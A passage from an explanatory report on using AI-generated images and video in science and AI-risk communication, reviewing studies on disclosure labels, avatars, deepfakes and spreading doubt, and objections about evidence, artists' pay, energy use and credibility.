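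People also reacted better when the newsroom said it had used AI to protect victims' privacy than when it said it wanted to save money or gave no reason. Li and Lu explain this by perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people think the newsroom was entitled to do what it did. Saving money, unlike protecting victims, mostly benefits the newsroom, and readers may wonder where else it has cut corners. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* makes the related argument that disclosure lowers trust because people assume humans do this kind of work.

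A science channel could have its own good reason to use AI-generated images, since nobody can take a cinematic photograph of the inside of a living cell's nucleus, or photograph an event that has not happened yet. But Li and Lu did not test that reason, and some viewers might think a simple drawing would have been enough.

The closest experiment on science images, *Familiarity Matters* (Eom, Middleton and colleagues, 2025), tested only the effect of labelling AI involvement. 742 American adults saw AI-generated Instagram posts about CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. The posts presented CRISPR as natural, as technological or in neutral terms, and some carried a notice that AI had been involved. Overall, the notice made no significant difference to how credible people found the posts.

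People who were more familiar with AI found the posts more credible with the notice, and people who were less familiar found them less credible. These reactions offset each other in the average. A channel whose viewers follow AI closely might therefore lose no trust by labelling its AI-generated pictures, while a school or a local newspaper might lose some. However, people who know AI well probably also differ from others in age and enthusiasm for technology, so familiarity may not be the cause.

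The study could also have missed a small overall effect. If half of the participants saw the notice, the margin of error on the difference was about 0.14 standard deviations. Because every post was AI-generated, the study did not test whether a human illustrator's pictures would have been more credible.

### When the label is the only difference

Researchers can isolate the effect of an AI label by putting it on something AI did not make. Long, Oyewole and colleagues did this in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, using genuine Instagram posts from the CDC, the main US public health agency. In December 2024, they randomly assigned 1,500 American adults to five groups and showed everyone the same four posts, on subjects such as hearing loss and skin cancer. One group saw a notice that AI had generated the posts, a second that AI had edited them, and a third that AI had not been used. The other two groups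 saw no notice, but one of them was told afterwards that the CDC had used AI without disclosing it.

People who saw a notice of AI use found the posts less credible and retained 17% less of the information. The posts were the same for everyone, so visual flaws such as strange hands or garbled text can't explain the difference. Perhaps people pay less attention to something they think a machine made. If so, a label could reduce how much people learn from AI-made lessons, which seemed to be about as much as they learned from human-made ones.

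Concealing the use of AI is also risky. Long and colleagues found that people trusted the CDC less, and thought it less transparent, if they learned about the AI afterwards than if they knew from the start. (The paper's abstract says that an upfront notice preserved the agency's credibility, while its main text says that the notice reduced it, but by less than a late revelation did.) According to a poster on the study, people who learned late were told that the CDC had been "caught", so a channel that corrected its own omission might well do less damage to its reputation.

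A label that specifies what AI did could help. Long and colleagues cite research by Altay and Gilardi, who found that people trust headlines labelled as AI-generated less because they assume AI did everything. When the researchers explained that AI had only helped, for example by making the text clearer, the effect disappeared. But in the CDC experiment, it made no difference whether the notice said "edited" or "generated", so changing one word is probably not enough. A science channel could try a full sentence, such as "We drew this cell with AI, and a biologist checked it".

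Labels don't always have an effect. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a disclaimer about uncertain training data on a chatbot that answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Among 508 people, the disclaimer did not significantly change how much they trusted the chatbot or believed its information, and their existing attitudes mattered more.

### Labels on misleading images

Platforms such as TikTok label AI-generated content partly to stop people from falling for fakes. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether such labels work, using two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post, with or without a label, containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading.

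Every label reduced belief in what the post claimed. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for a label saying that someone had altered, manipulated or fabricated the image. In the second, a label saying both that the image was AI-generated and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. A drop of 0.14 is small enough that about 44% of people who saw the "AI-generated" label would believe the post more than the average person who did not see it.

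The "AI-generated" label by itself made almost no difference to whether people said they would share or like the post. People share things for many reasons, including humor, so believing a post a little less may not stop them.

This study used only misleading images, so a drop in belief was desirable. The same drop would be harmful if the image were an accurate diagram of a virus. A drop of that size would also be at the limit of what the CRISPR experiment could reliably detect, so the two results don't contradict each other.

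People also seemed to read the label as a judgment of the post's accuracy. They said that "AI-generated" helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the post was true, even though a post can be true or false whether its image is AI-generated or a real photo. The label was meant only to tell people how the image had been made, and it did that much better.

If only some AI images are labelled, viewers who get used to the labels may assume that an unlabelled image is real. Wittenberg and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. They also note that some participants didn't notice the small banner under the picture, and more people would presumably miss it while scrolling through a busy feed. Two of the researchers had previously received funding from Google or Meta, which both label AI content, and the lead author later joined Meta.

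### Realistic and cartoon-like presenters

Some science channels use AI avatars, synthetic presenters that speak a script. Designers often worry about the "uncanny valley", the idea that almost-human figures make people uneasy. In *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, Baake, Schmitt and Metag therefore expected people to trust cartoon-like avatars more than realistic ones.

The study found the opposite. In early 2024, 491 people in Germany each watched one of four one-minute videos about gene therapy for colour blindness. All four used the same script, but the presenter was male or female and either realistic or cartoon-like. Participants then rated the presenter's expertise, integrity and benevolence (whether the presenter seemed to mean well) on five-point scales.

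People rated the realistic avatars higher on expertise, integrity and benevolence, but the effects were small. After allowing for other factors, such as trust in science, realism accounted for about 1% of the remaining variation in expertise ratings, 3% in integrity and 4% in benevolence. On expertise, however, the cartoon-like man had the highest average rating of the four avatars, at 3.91, and the cartoon-like woman had the lowest, at 3.44. Participants rated male avatars as more expert overall, so a channel that picks an avatar for its apparent expertise may just be exploiting a gender stereotype.

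Each kind of presenter appeared in only one video, so a more attractive face or smoother movement could have caused some of the differences. Roughly a fifth of the participants are missing from the main analyses, apparently because many answered "don't know". The realistic avatars scored only 2.90 out of 5 for realism, compared with 2.07 for the others. Newer avatars could be convincing enough to cause no unease, or they could be the first ones close enough to human to cause it.

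The videos had no labels or human presenters, so Baake and colleagues can say which kind of avatar people trusted more, but not whether people trust avatars less than they trust scientists.

### Visible flaws in a video

In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) tested whether flaws make an educational video less credible. They filmed an actor explaining viruses, altered the recording, and showed the versions to Americans in three experiments in 2023. On a seven-point scale, participants rated how accurate, authentic and believable the message was.

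The first experiment, with 333 people, used an ordinary distortion instead of AI. A faint second copy of the picture drifted ahead of the original and then behind it. This reduced average credibility from 6.2 to 5.8, although the actor's words were the same.

The second experiment had 355 participants and tested three changes: a weaker version of the same visual distortion, an echo on the voice, and sound that lagged one second behind the picture. People found the versions with the distorted picture or late sound less credible than the one with the echo, but none of the three was significantly less credible than the original. The paper's claim that visual distortions "reliably" lower credibility is therefore slightly too strong.

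The third experiment, with 365 people, is the most relevant to AI-made videos. The researchers replaced the actor's face, his voice or both with synthetic versions. They also asked participants whether they thought the video had been digitally altered.

| Version | Thought it was altered | Clearly less credible than the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 14% | – |
| Synthetic voice | 32% | No |
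| Synthetic face | 42% | No |
| Synthetic face and voice | 54% | Yes |

When both were synthetic, average credibility fell from 6.18 to 5.64. This drop of about half a standard deviation is larger than most of the label effects above, but people still found the video fairly credible. They also found the presenter less vivid, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that their AI-made language lesson gave a weaker sense of a teacher's presence.

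In the second and third experiments, participants answered multiple-choice questions before and after the video, and their improvement did not clearly differ between versions. But the narration contained all the information they needed, so a flawed face could not obscure any of it. A mistake in a diagram could harm learning more if viewers need the diagram to follow the explanation.

In all three experiments, people who thought someone had altered the video found it less credible. The correlation was strongest in the third, at −0.40. As in the newsletter experiment, suspicion may make a message less believable, but people who already find a message implausible may also start looking for signs of a fake.

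The synthetic face came from an older tool that produced small, low-resolution video. Current tools leave fewer visible flaws, but some suspicion may remain, since 14% of people thought even the untouched recording was altered and another 39% weren't sure.

### What viewers and researchers said about PaperTok

PaperTok is an experimental tool that turns an academic paper into a video of about 45 seconds. The researcher uploads a paper and chooses a script, and AI generates the voice and the scenes. In *PaperTok*, Cristobal, Shin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 members of the public and 18 researchers, most of them doctoral students. Each person watched three AI-made videos about the same paper, one from PaperTok and two from other tools, then said whether knowing that AI had made the videos affected their opinion of them.

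| Answer | Public | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted them less | 36% | 66.7% |
| No effect | 55% | 33.3% |
| Trusted them more | 5% | 0% |
| Did not know AI had made them | 4% | 0% |

The 36% is weak evidence that the use of AI reduced trust in the videos. People are bad at reporting how their attitudes have changed, as Graham and Coppock showed, and no comparison group watched the videos without knowing that AI had made them. The question also covered all three videos, so some of those who said they lost trust may have been thinking mainly of the one from a tool that reads out slang over footage of popular video games. Participants found that tool's videos the least credible of the three. PaperTok's videos scored 3.92 out of 5 for believability.

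The gap between the public and the researchers is uncertain too. The 66.7% figure represents only 12 of 18 researchers, and the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. A gap would not be surprising, though, because researchers have reputations to protect. When they used PaperTok on their own papers, one researcher's clip about classrooms included glittery butterflies, and another's clip about stereotypes included chains. Some researchers worried that viewers would dismiss anything that looked AI-made.

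The public was more forgiving. In written comments, people mostly judged the videos by whether they were clear, engaging and well made, and AI use bothered them mainly when an obvious mistake drew attention to it. This fits the deepfake experiment, in which credibility clearly fell only for the version that people most often thought was altered.

PaperTok ends each video with a picture of the paper's first page and the names of the paper's authors and the video's creator. All 18 researchers liked this, and several viewers said it made the video more credible. This is sensible because it gives viewers something to check. But Cristobal and colleagues did not test the videos without credits, so we don't know how much the credits help.

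### Does the doubt spread to genuine footage?

Watching AI-generated video may make people doubt real video they see afterwards. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed 100 people either AI-generated or human-made videos, then showed both groups human-made ones. The group that had started with AI-generated videos doubted the authenticity of the later videos more and was less confident in its own judgement, even though the AI-generated videos had been clearly disclosed as such.

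This could be a serious problem for a science channel. Suppose a video about volcanoes opens with a labelled AI-generated view of a magma chamber and then shows a real eruption. The viewer may now wonder whether the eruption is real. The problem would be even more serious for a channel about AI risk, because its best evidence may be a recording of an AI system misbehaving in a test. If the channel's AI-generated illustrations make viewers suspicious of that recording, a striking opening scene could do more harm than good.

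Viewers would also have an excuse to reject evidence they don't want to believe. AIhub's *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI* (2026) argues that when people can't judge an image by its quality or source, they fall back on what they already believe. They can then dismiss a real picture that challenges those beliefs as AI-made, or accept a fake one that supports them. As an example, the article questions whether everyone believes a real photo of the Earth from the Artemis II mission in April 2026.

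Labelling the AI clips might not prevent this, since participants in the MIT study knew which videos were AI-made. Labelling the channel's genuine footage instead might not help either, since in the CDC experiment, saying that a post was *not* made with AI did not make it more credible than saying nothing.

One study of 100 people cannot settle the question. With about 50 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, so the true effect could be much smaller than the measured one. Small studies that find an effect also tend to overestimate it, because they can only detect large differences. Participants may have guessed that the researchers expected them to become suspicious, and their doubts might have faded by the next day.

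The cause of the doubt is also unclear. Watching AI-generated video may have unsettled people, or the disclosure may have reminded them that such videos exist. The study could have tested this with a third group that watched human-made videos after reading a short notice about how realistic AI video has become. If that group became just as suspicious, avoiding AI would not protect a channel's genuine footage, because viewers get the same reminder from the news.

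The study imitated a social media feed, where people see clips from sources they may not know. They may react differently to a channel they have trusted for years. An experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* suggests that doubt about the media in general can help a trusted source. Digital Content Next's *AI increases misinformation and the value of trusted news* (2025) reports that some readers took a quiz on telling real photos from AI-generated ones, which made them more worried about trust in the media overall but more engaged with the newspaper. beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes* adds that after the quiz, readers visited the site more often and subscribers were more likely to stay.

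This finding is encouraging for channels with a good reputation, though Digital Content Next represents publishers, who would like it to be true. The newspaper also hadn't made the fakes and was offering readers a source without them, so a channel that fills its own videos with AI-generated scenes may not get the same benefit.

A better test would show several hundred people a video from a real science channel, with either AI-generated or human-made illustrations. A week later, half of them would watch genuine footage from the same channel, and the other half would watch genuine footage from a different one. The researchers could then see whether any doubt had lasted and whether it extended to other channels.

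## What are the objections to AI-generated images in science and AI risk communication?

The most serious objections to AI-generated images are that people may mistake them for evidence and that companies built the generators from artists' work without paying for it. A campaign that uses AI-generated images can also lose its audience's goodwill. The environmental objection is weak for a few still pictures but somewhat stronger for video. The strength of these objections depends largely on who uses a picture and what for, so a trainer with no budget has a better defence than a channel that spends $50,000 on a video.

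### Pictures that look like evidence

An AI-generated image can look as convincing as a photograph of a cell without recording anything that was in front of a microscope. Nan Li (2026) explains in *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI, tricking even academic journals* that scientific images used to carry authority partly because they were hard to make. Few people had the equipment, so viewers could assume that a picture from space came from a real observation.

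Specialists also misjudge these images. In 2024, journals withdrew two papers whose AI-generated figures showed structures that could not exist in nature. In April 2026, the *New England Journal of Medicine* withdrew a paper containing a clinical image that had been altered with AI. Li worries most about realistic images with small errors, which are more likely to get past a reviewer.

Li wants scientists to document where each image came from and how they made it, as they already do for data. On this view, the 1968 "Earthrise" photograph is valuable because people can trace it to astronauts, a camera and a documented mission. A generated copy could be just as beautiful but would have no such history.

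The objection is strong against pictures that document events but much weaker against illustrations, provided viewers can tell which they are looking at. Many scientific pictures are illustrations. Artists have long painted dinosaurs, for example, and an AI-generated dinosaur is no worse as evidence than a painted one.

AI risk campaigners can hardly avoid using illustrations, because most of the events they warn about have not happened. But they also have real evidence, such as transcripts of AI systems misbehaving in tests. Viewers could easily mistake an AI-generated screenshot of a chatbot threatening its user for one of those transcripts, but not a cartoon of the same scene.

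In 2023, Amnesty International's Norwegian branch used AI-generated images to portray police brutality during protests in Colombia. A spokesperson said the aim was to cover the events "without endangering anyone who was present", since many protesters had hidden their faces. The software developer Simon Willison agreed with critics that the images put Amnesty's credibility at risk. Protecting people is a good reason to use such images, and readers in Li and Lu's experiment on news images responded well to it. But a drawing would have protected the protesters equally well without suggesting that a photographer had been there.

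### Unpaid work and lost commissions

Companies train image generators on huge numbers of pictures, including many by artists who never agreed to this and received nothing for it. The generators compete with those artists for work, sometimes by imitating their style.

In April 2025, people debated at length online whether a movement concerned with AI risk should use AI art. One objection was that companies train image generators on artists' work without consent or payment. Some replied that human artists also learn by studying other people's pictures, and nobody expects them to pay for it. But an artist who puts a picture online may reasonably expect people to look at it without agreeing to let a company train on it. A generator can also serve millions of customers, while a human imitator can take only so many commissions.

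Another reply is that many users would never have hired an artist. For training sessions ahead of a conflict mediation in Uganda, one participant's wife had made 20 realistic images of land disputes, violence and the emotions people might feel. She could not have afforded an illustrator, so she would otherwise have had no pictures. Her husband thought the images were very useful, though he had not tested whether people learned more.

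He also said that nearly all the participants thought the people in the pictures were real. This is probably harmless when everyone knows the dispute is an example, but it could be dangerous in a real land conflict if someone thought a picture showed what a neighbour had done.

The Ugandan case is a good answer to the complaint that artists lose commissions, but not to the complaint that they weren't paid for the work used to train the generator, which applies whoever uses it. It also does little to excuse well-funded channels such as Rational Animations, which could clearly pay illustrators.

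A wealthy creator can also expect more criticism. In July 2025, the YouTube star MrBeast released a tool that generated thumbnails, the small pictures that advertise videos. Fortune (2025) reports that he removed it about a week later after other creators objected, and that he said he would replace it with links to artists who take commissions.

Campaigners with very little money have other options, such as free photographs or their own drawings. In a similar online discussion in 2026, a cartoonist suggested offering artists a token fee or holding a contest. A contest would save the campaigner money, but most entrants would work for nothing.

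### How much electricity does a picture use?

Critics often say that generating one image uses as much energy as charging a phone. The claim goes back to a 2023 paper by Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell. *Power Hungry Processing* measured the electricity that various AI models used. The least efficient image model tested needed about 11.5 watt-hours (Wh) per image. An early version of the paper compared this with an official US estimate of 12 Wh per phone charge. That estimate later rose to 22 Wh, which makes the same image equal to about half a charge. The average across the image models tested was 2.9 Wh, or about 13% of a charge.

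Newer measurements are mostly lower, but they vary widely. *The Hidden Cost of an Image* (Bertazzini, Albisani and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models that anyone can download and found that the least efficient used nearly 50 times as much energy as the most efficient. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (Iyengar, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a formula for predicting a model's energy use from the amount of computation it does. Energy use also depends on image size. Ruf, who worked on that second study, gives a range in *AI Image Generators* from 0.05 Wh for a small image to 3.58 Wh for a larger one.

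Generating video uses much more energy. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, found that a single clip used 26 to 1,160 kilojoules (about 7 to 322 Wh). *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates an average of 24.4 Wh for the graphics chips alone, and about 100 Wh including other electricity use, such as training the models. For comparison, Peters (2025), in *How much energy does AI really use?*, reports Google's figure for a typical text prompt.

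| Output | Energy (Wh) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Typical text prompt to Google's Gemini | 0.24 | Peters |
| One image, 17 downloadable models | 0.09–4.1 | Bertazzini and colleagues |
| One image, average in the 2023 study | 2.9 | Luccioni and colleagues |
| One video clip, downloadable models | 7–322 | Chung and colleagues |
| One video clip, estimated average with training | 100 | *Measured from the feed* |

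These figures are not strictly comparable. Chung and colleagues counted only the graphics chips, which account for 50–70% of a data centre's power. Luccioni and colleagues tested models one request at a time, which Chung and colleagues warn exaggerates energy use because the chips are partly idle. Many campaigners use commercial generators such as Midjourney, whose makers publish no data, according to Ruf.

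Still, a campaigner who generates 100 images at 2.9 Wh each uses only 0.29 kWh, a trivial amount. A filmmaker who generates 100 clips at 100 Wh each uses 10 kWh, about a third of what an average American household uses in a day. That would be negligible if spread over the 1.4 million hours people spent watching AI in Context's *AI 2027* video, but harder to justify for a video that hardly anyone watches.

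The environmental objection makes more sense as a worry about widespread use of AI-generated media. AI companies say that generated video causes less pollution than film crews and travel. Journalists replied that this ignores how many more videos people may make once they are cheap to produce, and Willison shares their doubts. A single channel has little influence on the total number of videos, though it may help make AI-generated video seem normal.

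### Hypocrisy and lost allies

A group that calls OpenAI reckless but uses ChatGPT's images on its website is easy to criticize as inconsistent. Participants in the 2025 debate argued that such images also advertise ChatGPT and may bring OpenAI more users, money and data. One compared a boycott to veganism because individuals can start either without waiting for governments to act.

They also worried about losing artists as allies. Many artists already oppose AI companies, and some opponents of AI art punish even a loose association with it. For example, a volunteer moderator of an online forum for the computer game *Balatro* said that AI art was allowed there. Someone replied that they would not have bought the game if they had known its creator approved. The creator then denounced AI art and removed the moderator.

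In reply, other participants said that using AI does not contradict believing it is powerful and dangerous. Campaigners may explain AI better if they know what it can do. Many of them use chatbots to help with writing, and companies trained chatbots on unpaid work too, so banning only AI-generated images can look arbitrary. People who use a free generator also use up the company's computing power without paying for it.

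Whether a group contradicts itself by using AI-generated images depends on what it campaigns against. ControlAI campaigns against superintelligence, and an image generator is not superintelligent, so ControlAI could use one without contradicting itself. A group that told people to boycott generative AI could not. But audiences may not make this distinction, and may distrust either group, just as people distrust a climate campaigner who flies to every meeting, even if the campaigner is right about the climate.

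It is unclear how many supporters AI art would put off. One participant said that an overwhelming majority of young people and people worried about AI strongly oppose it, but gave no evidence. Polls suggest that young Americans are more negative about AI than older ones, but those polls did not ask about AI art. Another participant feared that rejecting AI art would tie the movement to one political camp.

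### When the audience discusses the picture instead

In 2026, an activist shared comics about a heatwave and about farming's effect on the climate, and said that AI had made them. The discussion quickly turned to the use of AI. People complained about electricity and water use, copyright, drawing mistakes and bad taste, and overlooked the activist's points about the climate.

Hiding the use of AI might have avoided the argument. In the activist's informal tests, people often did no better than chance at picking which of two images was AI-made. The activist thought concealment would be wrong, and decided to usually not mention AI but to answer honestly if anyone asked. This compromise is risky because people who find out later can lose more trust than people who know from the start, as happened in the CDC experiment.

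People who comment are not a fair sample of an audience, though. Some readers may have understood the comics and said nothing. Nobody tested whether the same jokes with hand-drawn pictures would have changed more minds.

The cartoonist who suggested a contest also argued that comics are a special case, because the drawing conveys much of the message and people care how it was made. A plain AI-generated diagram in a lecture on AI risk would probably provoke less objection.

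### The Hank Green dispute

The best-known recent dispute about AI in science videos involved Hank Green, the YouTuber who made the SciShow episode sponsored by ControlAI. The dispute started with a picture, but most of it was about words.

On 22 July 2026, Green posted a video about stars that included a graphic of how a sphere's volume grows with its radius. Plagiarism Today's *The Hank Green AI Controversy* (2026) says the graphic was clearly AI-generated and its maths was wrong. Green apologised, said he had found it online while in a rush, and cut that part of the video. A creator can therefore use an AI-generated image without having generated it.

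The mistake also shows why "it's just an illustration" is a limited defense. A sphere with twice the radius has eight times the volume, and people learn something false from a graphic that gets such a relationship wrong, even if nobody mistakes it for a photograph.

A week later, Green said "I appreciate the pushback" in another video, and viewers thought he was reading a chatbot's reply aloud. According to The Free Press Journal's *YouTuber Hank Green Apologises*, they also noticed the episode's unusual number of on-screen corrections, on subjects like cat saliva and mantis shrimp vision.

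Green said he made up the line on the spot in response to his guest, but he admitted using ChatGPT for research. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m mortified’*, reports that Green apologised for relying on it too heavily and planned to pause his personal channel and two daily puzzles. An article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) goes further than the evidence, stating as fact that he accidentally read out AI phrasing left in a script, which he denies.

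Green was particularly open to a charge of inconsistency because he had complained about OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2, in an earlier video. The Daily Dot's *Pure fad, pure novelty* reports that he asked for a single reason why it should exist. But using a chatbot to find scientific papers is very different from filling a video with generated scenes. In Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos*, Kanta Dihal, who studies science communication at Imperial College London, says that a system to filter new research is useful because people can hardly keep up with the research themselves.

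People also asked whether AI had written one of Green's older videos, on knitting, for which he had already apologised the year before. He denied that it had. Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026) argues that neither disclosure nor denial reliably protects a creator. That may be true of the loudest critics, but nobody has published a survey of Green's viewers, so we don't know how many trust him less.

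### Robots and glowing brains

Misleading pictures of AI are older than image generators. News articles have long used stock pictures of white robots, glowing blue brains and streams of computer code, which don't look much like AI systems such as the software used to decide who gets a loan.

Better Images of AI, a project run by the British non-profit We and AI, offers a free library of alternative images, including pictures of data centres, the people who label training data, and everyday uses of AI. In a 2023 guide for the project, Dihal and Tania Duarte advise against the usual clichés, partly because they hide the people who build AI and are responsible for it.

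This advice is sensible, but there is less evidence that stock pictures change what people believe. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, menacing pictures of AI did not change support for developing it. The study did not measure understanding, so a picture of a robot could still have misled people about how AI works.

Image generators probably repeat clichés such as robots and brains when the prompt is vague, because they learn from existing pictures and captions. Researchers could check this by giving several generators the prompt "artificial intelligence" 100 times each and counting the images that show robots or brains. A more specific prompt, such as one for a bank clerk reading an automated decision, should help. But someone who knows enough to write that prompt could often find or take a suitable photograph instead.

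### Rules on use and disclosure

Some publishers and creators refuse to use AI-generated images. In June 2023, the journal *Nature* announced that it would not publish images or video made with generative AI, except in articles about AI. It argued that editors and readers need to be able to verify where images come from, and that generative AI tools do not identify their sources.

After the dispute, Green published five rules for his own work. One is "No image or music in a video will be generated by AI." He promises to do his best to remove any that gets in by accident, which would cover the graphic of the spheres. He also rules out AI-written scripts, says he will never trust a chatbot's output as a source, and commits to linking to primary sources in his educational videos. The rules don't prevent him from using a chatbot to find papers, or require him to tell viewers when he has done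 so.

UTS points out that neither YouTube nor any regulator makes creators follow such standards. Cobb (2026) reports in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* that many creators and the companies they work with are reconsidering their use of AI. Joe Hanson, who presents the science series *Be Smart*, told Scientific American that no single rule will suit everyone. He thinks creators should be honest with their audiences and use the reaction as a guide. This approach could protect a creator's reputation, but it doesn't help artists if the audience doesn't care about them.

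For future campaigns, the activist with the comics plans to work mostly from personal photographs and free stock images, and to use AI for small edits, text and simple backgrounds.

Li favours disclosure over a ban. She thinks scientists may need to say whether they used AI to make or change an image, what it represents and how they verified it. They should also say whether it is an observation, a simulation or an illustration. An AI risk channel could do this in a caption, for example: "Illustration made with AI. This event has not happened. An engineer checked the diagram." The channel should include the last sentence only if an engineer has checked the diagram. Checking led the makers of the Atlas of AI Risks to replace some of their pictures.
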